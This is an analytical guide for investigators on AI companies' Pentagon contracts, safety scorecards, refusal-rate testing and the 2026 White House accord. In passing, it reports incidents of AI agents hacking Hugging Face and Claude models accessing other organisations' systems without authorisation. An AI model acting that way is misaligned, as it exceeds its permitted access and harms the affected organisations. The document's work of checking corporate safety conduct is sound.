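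At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label later that day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that late that night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and the Pentagon announced it two days later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Courts have since split over the government's actions, and the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports.

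OpenAI had already accepted the main term when it appeared to give way overnight. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported, while Anthropic was still negotiating, that OpenAI had agreed to the "all lawful uses" clause for GenAI.mil. OpenAI supplied ordinary ChatGPT with its standard safeguards, whereas Google and xAI had accepted the clause and removed some restrictions from their models. The Intercept obtained a document, signed on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. An investigator who dated OpenAI's accommodation to 27 February would therefore place it at least three weeks too late.

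### Six questions to ask about a clause

A stated limit has force in a contract only if it would stop the government from doing something it could otherwise do. An investigator can test this with six questions:

1. Does the contract forbid the use, or only repeat existing law? To find out, think of a use that is lawful but would break the company's promise, and see whether the contract allows it.
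2. Who decides whether a use is lawful? If the customer decides, the company may have no way to object until a court or an inspector disagrees.
3. Does the limit survive a change in the law? A ban on "unlawful surveillance" shrinks whenever surveillance law loosens.
4. Can the company refuse a request, monitor use or withdraw? These are separate rights, and a company may have one without the others.
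5. Do the company's technical safeguards stay in place, and who can change them?
6. Is the full text public?

Each answer should be yes, no, partly or unknown, with the exact wording beside it. "Unknown" must not count as "no", because unpublished clauses may strengthen or weaken a limit.

The test shows whether a contract upholds a company's promise, but not whether the company should have the power to limit how a government uses its AI. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance'", and the department argued that it should handle national security under the law without a private company dictating terms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, also told The Intercept that she worries about companies making wartime decisions that belong to states.

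### What OpenAI's contract forbids

In March, The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take Anthropic's place at the Pentagon with the same two limits, if the Pentagon had banned Anthropic for insisting on them. One possible answer is that the companies' public promises are similar but their contract terms are not. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official for foreign assistance, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He said the compromise referred to existing legal authorities and included some agreed safety mechanisms.

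The excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI told the public that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But under the contract, the system may not "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't restrict use where human control isn't already required. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap, because it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

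In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main constraint is a department policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She asked how the department decides what is appropriate and whether it plans to change the directive. On the first question, then, the contract is weaker than OpenAI's public promise about weapons.

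Repeating the law still has some value, because if the Pentagon used the system illegally, it would also be breaking its contract, which could give OpenAI grounds to leave. But somebody has to establish that the use was illegal, and the published wording does not specify who. In a later statement on oversight, OpenAI wrote that such decisions belong to "authorized agencies and legally constituted oversight bodies", so the company would probably defer to the government, at least at first.

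OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen its limits. The published excerpts only weakly support this. They give the weapons directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control has no date. The surveillance statutes have years in their titles, but those years don't fix which version applies, since Congress has amended the statutes many times. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, the published wording would probably permit more than it does now. An unpublished clause could fix the rules as they stood at signing, and OpenAI could settle the question by releasing any such clause.

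### Safeguards outside the wording

OpenAI's main reply is that the wording is only one of several protections. It runs the models in the cloud, with safeguards it controls and can update. It says it has not supplied versions without safety training, and that staff with security clearances will stay involved. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow.

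OpenAI contrasts this with rivals that had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings partly support the comparison with Anthropic. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything. Anthropic also could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic's contract forbade more than OpenAI's does, but Anthropic had less chance of noticing a breach.

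The cloud argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. Running the model in the cloud makes it hard to use an OpenAI model in a drone that has to work without a connection. But a model in the cloud could still choose a target and send it to a weapon that steers itself. The excerpts don't make clear whether the model would then be "independently directing" the weapon.

OpenAI's control over its safeguards could also conflict with the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses. For example, a classifier might block a lawful request for help with surveillance. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over such safeguards, but the published clauses don't establish whether that discretion overrides the Pentagon's right. The Pentagon had proposed a model with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected that wording. The contract of 27 February includes a section with the same heading as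 the proposal, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out its entire text.

The right to withdraw is also hard to assess. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms, but a lawful use would seldom violate them. The 2025 awards were Other Transaction Agreements, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*. These fall outside many of the usual federal purchasing rules, so a company's right to leave depends heavily on what it negotiated. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a supplier that refused the Pentagon, which would make leaving look riskier.

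### Bulk data bought from brokers

Purchased data is a good test of any promise against mass surveillance. Data brokers sell detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and the government can buy them without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI can now combine these records into a full picture of any person's life, for millions of people at once. Legal experts told Fortune (2026) that the law may have a gap here, so the practice may be both legal and what most people would call mass surveillance.

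Suppose a Pentagon office buys location records for 10 million phones in the United States and asks a model to identify everyone who attended two protests. OpenAI's first published text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A government lawyer could argue that commercially available data is not private, and that a search with a defined purpose is not unconstrained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that this text left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs". OpenAI had nevertheless told the public it was confident its models could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

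After heavy criticism, Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. OpenAI published the new language on 2 March, though Axios' sources said the two sides had not yet formally signed it. Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states that the department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported.

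The amendment appears to prohibit the protest search, which is deliberate and uses purchased data to identify Americans. Small changes to the example make the answer less certain:

- An analyst is looking for a foreign spy, and the model profiles thousands of Americans along the way. The Pentagon could call that incidental, and the amendment covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance.
- The broker has replaced names with numbers, but the model could work out who people are from where they sleep. The excerpts do not define "identifiable".
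- The office runs a single search and never follows anyone over time. It could argue that this is not "tracking" or "monitoring", though "surveillance" might still cover it.

The amendment opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer could use to argue that the sentence forbids only what the law already forbids. On that reading, the words about purchased data would have almost no effect, since buying such data is generally legal. The more natural reading is that the amendment adds a restriction beyond existing law, but its wording is loose enough that the department could contest the restriction.

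OpenAI also announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. It has not published a clause requiring one. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, told NBC News that he had come to doubt that the clause exists, according to the San Antonio Observer. His doubt is reasonable, but the clause could be in a side letter or a part of the contract that OpenAI cannot release.

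An investigator also has to know what the company means by its promise. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the illegal activities it prohibits. If the promise covers only illegal surveillance, lawful analysis of purchased data would not break it, however many people the data covered. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) set out principles that apply to its existing Pentagon work and bind OpenAI but not the Pentagon. It also restated the ban on mass domestic surveillance as a contractual restriction.

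### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Google's models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. The oversight condition may also apply to mass surveillance as well as autonomous weapons, in which case the clause would allow mass surveillance under human supervision. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly mentions target selection.

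Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson defended the work by citing logistics, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure, uses that were never in dispute.

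The table applies the six questions to Anthropic's old terms and to the published or reported wording for OpenAI and Google.

| Question | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI, as amended | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids a lawful use? | Yes, for both surveillance and weapons | Surveillance: partly. Weapons: no | Doubtful |
| Who decides what is lawful? | Unknown, but the bans did not depend on legality | Unknown | Unknown; Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
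| Survives a change in law? | Yes, while the terms applied | OpenAI says yes; the excerpts give weak support | Unknown |
| Can the company refuse, monitor or withdraw? | No direct view of use; other rights unknown | OpenAI says it can monitor, and leave after a breach | No veto; other rights unknown |
| Technical safeguards stay? | Partly; monitoring could not block requests | OpenAI says yes, at its discretion | Google adjusts them on request |
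| Full text public? | No | No | No |

Google and OpenAI both describe their limits as no mass surveillance and no autonomous weapons, so comparing their public statements would miss most of these differences. A column for xAI would be almost entirely unknowns. Officials and reporters agree that xAI accepted all lawful uses, but nobody has published the clauses of its contract.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI's parent), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, but not Anthropic. The agreements shared the standard "lawful operational use". Warren wrote in July that the department had given Congress no other details of the terms, and asked for the full language of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms that it denied Anthropic. The answer would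 test Lewin's account. She asked, too, whether OpenAI's wording on 1 May matched that of 28 February, which should show whether the March amendment was signed and kept.

### What an excerpt can hide

Contracts often define ordinary words in unusual ways and put important terms in annexes. Many have an order-of-precedence clause that determines which document prevails when two conflict. If a contract ranks the government's right to all lawful uses above the company's usage policy, a ban in that policy may have no effect. None of OpenAI's excerpts includes such a clause, so readers could misjudge the contract even where the excerpts seem clear.

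Companies also choose which contract excerpts to publish, and they have an incentive to choose the most reassuring ones. When critics found the gap for purchased data, OpenAI negotiated new wording instead of pointing to an existing clause that closed it. This suggests, but does not prove, that no such clause existed.

An investigator also has to confirm that a document is the final version. The Intercept requested only signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft, yet both OpenAI and the Pentagon disowned the one about refusal rates. It is worth matching the modification number and date to a signed page before quoting a clause.

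Missing sections can also mislead. OpenAI's February contract has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight", and The Intercept found no equivalent in the papers it received for Google and xAI. But it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, where such a section would most likely appear. A single contract may also cover only part of a company's work with the government. Poulson found that OpenAI had a separate contract with US Cyber Command when it announced its surveillance amendment, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that the amendment applies to that contract.

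Even a complete contract would not show how the military uses a model on a classified network, and the company that supplies the model may not know. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

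## Checking whether conduct changed, not only the text

A company can leave a safety policy unchanged while doing less to follow it. It might test a model for a week instead of a month, or approve exceptions more readily. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In company emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Comparing versions of OpenAI's policies would not reveal a decision like that.

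A policy can also change while practice stays the same. Anthropic, for example, kept its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse when it dropped its pause pledge.

### What to measure

The table lists conduct that outsiders can at least partly observe. An investigator should record each item for several months before and after a deal.

| Conduct | What to record | How a change can mislead |
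|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Days from the start of final tests to release | Automation may do the same work faster |
| Tests | Which tests the company ran and which results it published | A company may retire a test that its models have outgrown |
| Outside evaluators | Who got access, to which version, for how long, and what they may publish | Five evaluators with a day each may learn less than one with a month |
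| Safety staff and computing power | Headcount, and both the share and the amount of computing | Companies define safety work differently |
| Exceptions | Cases where leaders waived a rule or overruled safety staff | Companies seldom publish them |
| Incidents | Number, severity and delay before disclosure | More reports may reflect more openness |
| Lobbying | Public and private positions on each bill, including amendments | A trade association may argue the opposite on the company's behalf |
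| Refusals | Share of a fixed set of requests that the model turns down | A better model may refuse fewer harmless requests |

Shares and amounts can move in opposite directions. Safety's share of Anthropic's research computing was 6% in the sample week of July 2026. If that share fell to 5% while total research computing doubled, safety work would get two-thirds more computing than before.

A company can make exceptions without breaking its own rules. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. If OpenAI's leaders overrode the group more often after a government deal, the company's conduct would change even though it still complied with its policy.

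Incident counts are hard to compare between companies, because a company that has reported no incidents may have safer models or may not have looked for any. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

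### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

The Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), watermarking, and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave a point only where those documents showed that the company had done what it promised.

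The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers handled unclear cases:

- Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.
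- Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.
- The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in one place and full marks in the other.

The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which left about seven disputed indicators per company. They settled these in discussion with their co-authors. Two people who each guessed "yes" at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the scores, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.5. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little.

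The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* also noted that companies might have made the same efforts without the pledge. After Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the pledge. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

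Declining to comment is weak evidence of a retreat. A more useful test would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from late 2025, after a year under an administration that had not asked for the commitments. Any practices that had disappeared would be worth studying more closely.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. The point is given for having an agreement, so a company would keep the point even if testers got access a day before release instead of a month.

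### The newest scorecards

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. These scores measure what companies say they will do, so they cannot detect a change in conduct, but they help an investigator pick out the promises that are specific enough to check.

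The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an index that covers both what companies promise and what they do. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. FLI gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and FLI averaged their grades.

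| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The lower grades for OpenAI and xAI may reflect worse conduct, but the index changed too. FLI added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI also did not return the survey, although it had returned the previous one.

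The index's indicator for military use is relevant because it concerns work for governments. The index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on an Iranian school. Amodei said such a use would not break the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. A company can therefore get a low grade for conduct that its promises allow, so an investigator checking for broken promises has to examine the evidence behind the grade.

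The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) refers to changes in the text of the pledges. Reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. This does not show that any of the companies had reached a threshold and failed to pause.

FLI's own views also affect the results. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another rewards them for answering FLI's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is partly fair for indicators that depend on monitoring users, but the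 lack of monitoring is also a risk, so a lower score may be justified.

FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Investigators studying deals should compare individual indicators rather than total scores, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the total. For example, a company could give government testers earlier access and, in the same deal, relax its limits on surveillance.

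FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest index nine days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which makes the index a useful "before" measurement for that dispute. The next edition could provide the "after" measurement if FLI keeps its indicators and evidence rules the same.

### Testing a model before and after a deal

What a model refuses is the one kind of conduct that outsiders can measure without the company's help. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a company loosened its limits on surveillance after signing a contract. A simple test has five steps:

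1. Write a fixed set of requests that the company says its model should refuse, such as asking it to identify everyone at a protest from phone records. Keep the set private so that the company can't train the model on it.
2. Write a control set of requests that the model should also refuse but that have nothing to do with the deal, such as help with defrauding pensioners.
3. Put both sets to the model before and after the deal. Record the date, the exact model version, the settings, any standing instructions, and whether access was through an app or directly through the company's programming interface.
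4. Remove the dates and version names, shuffle the answers, and have two people grade each one as a refusal or not.
5. Subtract the change in the control set from the change in the surveillance set.

If a model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 90% on surveillance requests and from 95% to 94% on control requests, the surveillance rate has fallen by four percentage points more than the control rate. If both rates fall by five points, the model has probably become more permissive in general.

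Testers would also benefit from a third set, made up of harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as asking how to stop a phone from revealing its location. Companies try to reduce needless refusals, and an update meant to do that can accidentally let through some harmful requests.

The number of requests depends on the size of the change the investigator wants to detect. For two separate samples, the usual approximation is:

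n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of requests in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates before and after. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 95% to 90%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

With only 100 requests per period, the chance of detecting the same fall is about 27%, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that conduct stayed the same. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 requests per period.

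Subtracting the control set's results adds random variation. If refusals in that set stay at 95%, the investigator needs about 730 requests per set in each period. Using the same requests in both periods usually reduces this number, because differences between two samples of requests no longer affect the comparison. If 6% of requests go from refused to answered and 1% go the other way, about 220 requests are enough for the simple comparison without a control. But ten rewordings of one request provide much less information than ten different requests.

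### New versions and government-only models

AI companies replace their models every few months, so answers collected before and after the deal will often come from different versions. A new version differs in its training data, abilities and general caution, any of which could change its refusals even if the deal had no effect.

Companies often keep older model versions available for a while, so testers can compare old and new versions to narrow down the source of a change. Suppose an old version refuses 95% of a set of requests in January and 94% in June, while a new version refuses 88% in June. Most of the change then came with the new version. If the old version had also dropped to 88%, the likely cause would be a change to the filters or instructions around the model. Neither result shows why the company made the change.

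The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" is an obvious subject for this kind of test. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, which gave companies a commercial reason to adjust their models' political answers. Graders could compare answers to mirrored questions, such as the same question about a Republican and a Democratic president, with disputed but non-political questions as the control. Refusal rates would be a poor measure here. Answers from before the order are hard to get because companies have withdrawn many models from early 2025, but anyone who kept a copy of an open model can still run it.

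None of these tests covers a model that only the government can use. Anthropic had a looser usage policy for the Pentagon, so testing the public version of Claude would have missed the difference. A company could likewise respond to the "woke AI" order by changing only the version it sells to agencies. Unchanged answers from the public model wouldn't show whether the government's version had changed. Someone with access to that version would have to run the requests on it.

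### The White House accord as a test set in advance

Someone studying past events can choose the evidence that fits a theory. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 offers a way to avoid this, because its first deadlines are still to come. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

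The accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal weight and says companies "should" do these things. The accord's last lines are firmer, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord therefore contains a promise, but in September it had no dates and few details to check.

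On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. The last two columns below give a proposed standard for judging the steps, which an investigator should settle before the first deadline.

| Deadline | Step | Counts as met | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company identifies the team, its head and its duties | A general statement that staff work on safety |
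| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company or the auditor confirms a signed contract that covers the company's controls | Negotiations, or a contract only to test a model's abilities |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | A public document with dated steps | A promise to publish one later |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Written standards are in force, and the auditor or company confirms it | A draft |
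| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Directors who are not executives met and reviewed compliance | A meeting of the full board |

The last step is weakly worded. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company that tried to arrange a meeting and failed would still have kept its word, so the investigator should record separately whether the committee met.

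Each result should be "met", "not met" or "unknown". If a company publishes nothing, the result is normally "unknown", because the accord does not require companies to publish audit reports. But the companies agreed to announce the roadmap, so a company that publishes nothing about it by 31 December has missed that step.

A company can meet every deadline without changing what it does. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the commitments go little further than existing ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". A further column should therefore record whether each team, auditor or committee existed before 29 September. xAI could show the clearest change, since in June the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI has a safety team with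 staff and authority by January, its conduct will have changed, though the accord may not be the only reason.

Hiring an auditor is also weak evidence that the audit will be good. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications or testing methods, or specify what happens if an auditor finds a serious problem. Stan adds that auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The investigator should record who pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and whether the auditor may publish, then check again once the first audits are due under their contracts.

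A company may choose its auditor to accommodate officials. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their supposed ideological leanings, including ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. If a company replaced an experienced evaluator with a less experienced one that officials preferred, it would still meet the December deadline, but the audit might be worse.

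The companies may also have gained something from the accord. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests this could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei had sought for talks between rivals about slowing down. The accord also let the administration hold off on new rules. An investigator should log what the companies' meetings produce alongside the five dated steps, because a shared standard lower than a company's existing practice could lead that company to do less.

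## Testing whether the accommodation caused the change

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the pledge to pause. The same day, Axios reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until Friday to lift its limits on military use of Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the combination as chilling and pointed out that neither Anthropic's announcement nor Time's report mentioned the Pentagon.

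A company under threat has a motive to please the people threatening it, so the claim that Anthropic would have kept the pledge without pressure from the Pentagon deserves a proper test. A more modest claim is that the pressure affected only the date or the wording of the change. Evidence against the first claim may not count against the second, so an investigator should test them separately.

### Anthropic's reasons and the drafting history

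Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had not settled whether they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet some of the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also cited competition from less careful developers in the policy itself.

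The political climate is a reason that involves the government but not a bargain. If Anthropic dropped the pledge because the federal government had lost interest in regulating AI, then government policy influenced the company without a threat or a trade. An investigator should record that kind of influence separately.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote on the day of its release that he had first pushed for it in February 2025. He described a long, laborious process and said he had collected private comments on previews. Alongside the policy, Anthropic also published its first risk report and safety roadmap, which must have taken at least weeks to prepare. But no dated draft is public, so the evidence for a year of drafting is mainly Karnofsky's word. KRDO, a US broadcaster, carried a report in which an unnamed source said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. That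 source may well have worked for Anthropic, so the report adds little to the company's own account.

### Order of events

A cause has to come before its effect, so the first step is to put both sets of dates in one table.

| Date | Anthropic's policy | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karnofsky starts pushing for a rewrite | |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1 | Starts using Claude Gov |
| May 2025 | Version 2.2 keeps the pledge | |
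| September 2025 | | Demands Claude for "all lawful uses" |
| 9 January 2026 | | Hegseth orders similar wording into all AI contracts |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic says one danger threshold is getting harder to rule out | |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the pledge | Hegseth's ultimatum |

The ultimatum almost certainly came too late to produce the new text, but the pressure began much earlier. Fortune (2026) described months of negotiations before the ultimatum. Anthropic later told an appeals court that the demand to allow all lawful uses dated from September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That left about five months in which the demand could have influenced the drafts.

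Karnofsky made his proposal seven months before the Pentagon's demand, but that doesn't show Anthropic had already decided to adopt it. Anthropic published version 2.2 in May 2025, three months after he began, with the pledge still in it. Its leaders must have decided at some point between February 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes the demand.

Even without government pressure, Anthropic may have changed its commitments because its models were approaching thresholds that would trigger new requirements. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it could not easily rule out that its newest models had reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, it dropped the requirement to write a safety case when a model crossed this threshold. That requirement may not have been much of a burden, since Anthropic was already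 writing sabotage reports, but the requirements at higher thresholds would have been. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to meet the security requirements in that time without pausing or something close to it.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a policy on reporting breaches that was already aligned with version 3.0. If staff received it before the 24th, version 3.0 existed before the ultimatum, but that would not show that the company had decided before September.

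### What the Pentagon demanded

If a company changes its policy to satisfy officials, the change should give them something they want. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which concerns what a customer may do with a finished model. The pause pledge covered whether Anthropic would train and release new models, so dropping it did not give the Pentagon any additional uses of Claude.

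Another change in version 3.0 seems to go against the Pentagon's interests. Anthropic had promised to secure its models against theft by states in the future, but it replaced that promise with a recommendation for the whole industry. A military customer would presumably prefer a supplier that protects its models from foreign governments.

There could still be an indirect link. A customer that depends on new models might dislike a supplier that has promised to stop making them in some circumstances. Officials might also have seen the pledge as an example of the "utopian idealism" that Hegseth rejected in his January memorandum. To support either idea, an investigator would need evidence that an official had raised the pledge. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the negotiations in some detail, and its account is about usage limits.

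By the same test, Pentagon pressure almost certainly caused Anthropic's agreement to remove most of its usage restrictions. The Pentagon's demand came first, and Anthropic agreed to part of what it asked for. The concession probably never took effect because the talks collapsed, but it is a much better example of the Pentagon changing Anthropic's position than the pause pledge is.

### Comparing Anthropic with other companies

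Other companies can show what might have happened without the ultimatum. In April 2025, ten months before the ultimatum, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

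When several companies make a similar change and only one of them has faced an ultimatum, they probably share a reason. The obvious candidate is competition, but all the American companies also deal with an administration that dislikes regulation, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of the administration.

Researchers can estimate the effect of the pressure by subtracting the other companies' average change from Anthropic's, as with the control set in a refusal test. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose coders rate how firmly each policy commits a company to stop, from 0 to 10. If Anthropic's rating falls from 7 to 2 while the average for five rivals falls from 5 to 3, the estimated effect is a drop of three points (five minus two).

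With so few companies, however, such a difference is hard to distinguish from chance. A permutation test calculates how often a result this large would appear if the label "threatened" were assigned to a company at random. If Anthropic's rating fell furthest of the six, only one of the six possible assignments gives a result that large, so the test returns 1 in 6, or 17%. Researchers usually want 5% or less, but with six companies the test can't return less than 17%, even if Anthropic had deleted its entire policy and the others had changed nothing.

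Adding companies helps only a little. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and including them all would lower the minimum p-value to 1 in 12, or about 8%. Several of those companies are far from the frontier and may never have expected to need a pause. Studying more cases of pressure would help more. If officials had threatened three of six companies, there would be 20 ways to choose which three were threatened, and the minimum would be 5%.

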